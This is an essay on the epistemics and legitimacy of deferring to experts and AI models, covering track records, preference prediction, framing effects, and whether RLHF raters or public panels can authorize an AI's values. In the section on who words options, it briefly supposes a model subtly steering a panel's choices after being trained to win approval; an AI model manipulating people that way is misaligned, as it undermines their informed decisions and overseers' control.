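A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the first expert has greater expertise, but warns that quick, smooth replies may show only that someone is a practiced debater. The warning applies even more to language models, which write fluently whether or not they are right.

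Agreement can mislead too, because experts, like raters, can share errors. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru says, so their agreement adds no further evidence. Agreement among several copies of one model may add little for the same reason. Qualifications have a similar weakness, because experts award them to people who share their methods and basic beliefs.

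An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites an analysis of new cancer drugs in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, but only 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies did. A company's report that its own model outperforms doctors calls for similar caution.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can have. Most people can't calculate whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether a prediction was right. Likewise, someone who can't repair an air conditioner can tell whether a repair worked. Some successes, such as choosing an effective drug from tens of thousands, are very unlikely to be luck. Once novices have identified a few experts this way, they have some reason to trust the people those experts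 train or recommend.

Patients can't observe some of the important effects of a dose. A patient may see an infection clear up, but can't see that the dose raised the risk of liver failure from one in 10,000 to three in 10,000. Detecting that increase takes statistics on many thousands of patients, and the patient has to trust whoever collected them. It is therefore rational for a patient to defer on some aspects of a treatment and remain unsure about others.

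Track records don't help with a disputed tradeoff, because no later event will show everyone that the extra chance of survival was worth the nausea. Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, make this point about moral disagreement generally. If two dermatologists disagree about whether a mole is cancerous, a biopsy can settle it, but no comparable test can show which of two moral views is correct. They conclude that people who reasonably disagree with a model on moral questions have no good reason to defer to it as a moral expert.

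### Predicting what people would want

A model might still learn to predict a person's informed preference, which is what they would choose if they knew and understood the relevant facts. Suppose 70% of patients' first answers match their choices after a long consultation, and a model predicts those later choices correctly for 85% of patients. The model's predictions are then better evidence of what informed patients would choose than the patients' first answers are.

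However, the developer needs informed patients' choices to calculate the 85% figure, and would need more of them to check whether it still holds for other treatments. The model may also have to ask about a person's tastes before it can predict them, as in the experiment where it couldn't guess that someone liked poems about the sun.

Even a very accurate prediction of a patient's choice doesn't replace the patient's permission. If 95% of patients agree to an operation once a doctor has explained it, the doctor still may not operate on a new patient without asking. This is true even for patients who would have agreed, because asking leaves the decision with them as well as finding out what they want.

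The case for using predictions is stronger when the patient can't answer. In a 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, relatives and other people deciding on behalf of patients predicted the patients' treatment preferences correctly 68% of the time. If a model did better, doctors would have good reason to consult it about an unconscious patient. When a patient is awake and the model's prediction differs from their choice, the difference could be a reason to ask them whether they have overlooked something.

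People's choices may depend on which facts they hear and how those facts are described. If so, there may be no single choice that a fully informed patient would make.

### Who words the options

Ivanković raises framing effects as a problem for Christiano's division of labor. Citizens may know their own values and still express them badly, because they respond differently to equivalent descriptions of the same options. People who understand these effects can steer a decision while appearing to leave it to others, and Ivanković argues that a theory of democracy has to take such people into account.

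In a 1982 study, McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the statistics described how many patients survived, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same statistics described how many died. The effect was no smaller among doctors than among patients.

Such choices still have some value despite this result. If the wording about deaths moved people only toward radiation, then 18% would choose radiation under either wording, 56% would choose surgery under either, and the wording would decide the choice for only the remaining 26%. Surgery also had a majority under both wordings (82% and 56%), so a panel that voted by majority would have chosen it either way.

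A developer could therefore show each wording to half of a panel and count the question as undecided if the two halves reach different majorities. This catches only the wording differences someone thinks to test. Whoever writes the question also chooses which treatments to list and which side effects to mention. If a model does this work, it could influence the panel in ways the developer doesn't notice, especially if training has rewarded it for winning people's approval. It would be safer to have the options written by people with opposing views or by an outside body with no stake in the result.

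### Who authorized the raters?

The 40 or so InstructGPT contractors lacked the authority that Coyne allows representative groups, because OpenAI had screened them for agreement with its researchers. Even a random sample of 40 can miss a population's views by about 15 percentage points. A company that screened and overruled its raters but called them representatives of the public would be committing what Coyne calls misattribution, and it could then blame them for the behavior of a model they had never controlled.

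Schuster and Kilov argue that better sampling wouldn't give RLHF democratic legitimacy, even if everyone affected took part. Suppose the public disagrees about whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on the waiting list for an organ. In a referendum, voters can debate a stated policy and know what their votes mean. In RLHF, raters judge particular cases, and training turns their judgments into a policy that nobody stated beforehand, so they can't debate it in advance. Even afterwards, they can't tell how their own ratings affected it.

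The public can vote on written principles instead. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to help choose rules for a chatbot, and they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. They agreed on most statements, but two groups disagreed about some, including whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights. Schuster and Kilov object that the participants couldn't foresee how a model would apply the principles they chose. For example, a system advising judges might recommend long sentences for minor drug offenses in the name of the common good.

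Ordinary laws have a similar weakness, because voters can't foresee how a court will interpret a word such as "reasonable". Legislatures can change the law after they see how courts apply it. A panel that votes on principles once and never sees the results can't do the same. It would come closer to having real authority if it reviewed the model's decisions and could revise the principles.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, opposes wider and deeper public participation in AI. He argues that legitimacy doesn't require it, that it duplicates existing institutions, and that the resources it requires lead to injustices. He also thinks it creates its own moral blind spots and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative bodies that carry out collective decisions more democratic.

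According to Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, Himmelreich thinks participation might be worth the burden where a system coerces people or has pervasive effects on them. But he thinks that AI creates no new coercion and that any pervasive effects come from the underlying social structures. Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people in modern societies can no longer opt out of AI, since medicine, finance and the courts depend on it. They want representative groups, rather than everyone, to take part and to have real power over decisions, including the power to refuse a system altogether.

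Himmelreich's objection is strongest for questions such as drug doses, where regulators with scientific staff already answer to elected governments. A public panel there would add expense and probably make the answers worse. The objection is weaker for questions such as how a chatbot should present a tradeoff between nausea and survival to millions of patients, if no public body oversees that choice.

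Schuster and Kilov's own proposal is close to Himmelreich's. People often accept the decisions of unelected officials and car designers because elected bodies supervise them and because they can give reasons that others can contest. Schuster and Kilov want the same for AI systems, provided that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the decision. A patient could then see how much weight a model gave to nausea when it recommended a treatment, and could change that weight.

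Some members of the public seem to want this kind of control for the people a decision affects. Moats and Ganguly (2025), in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, review a program in which OpenAI funded ten teams to design ways for the public to help shape AI. They quote a participant's advice about whether to continue a pregnancy: "the most important thing is you and what you want to do". A representative panel might likewise use its authority to let each patient decide about their own treatment. It would still have to make the decisions that no patient can make alone, such as who should receive a scarce organ.
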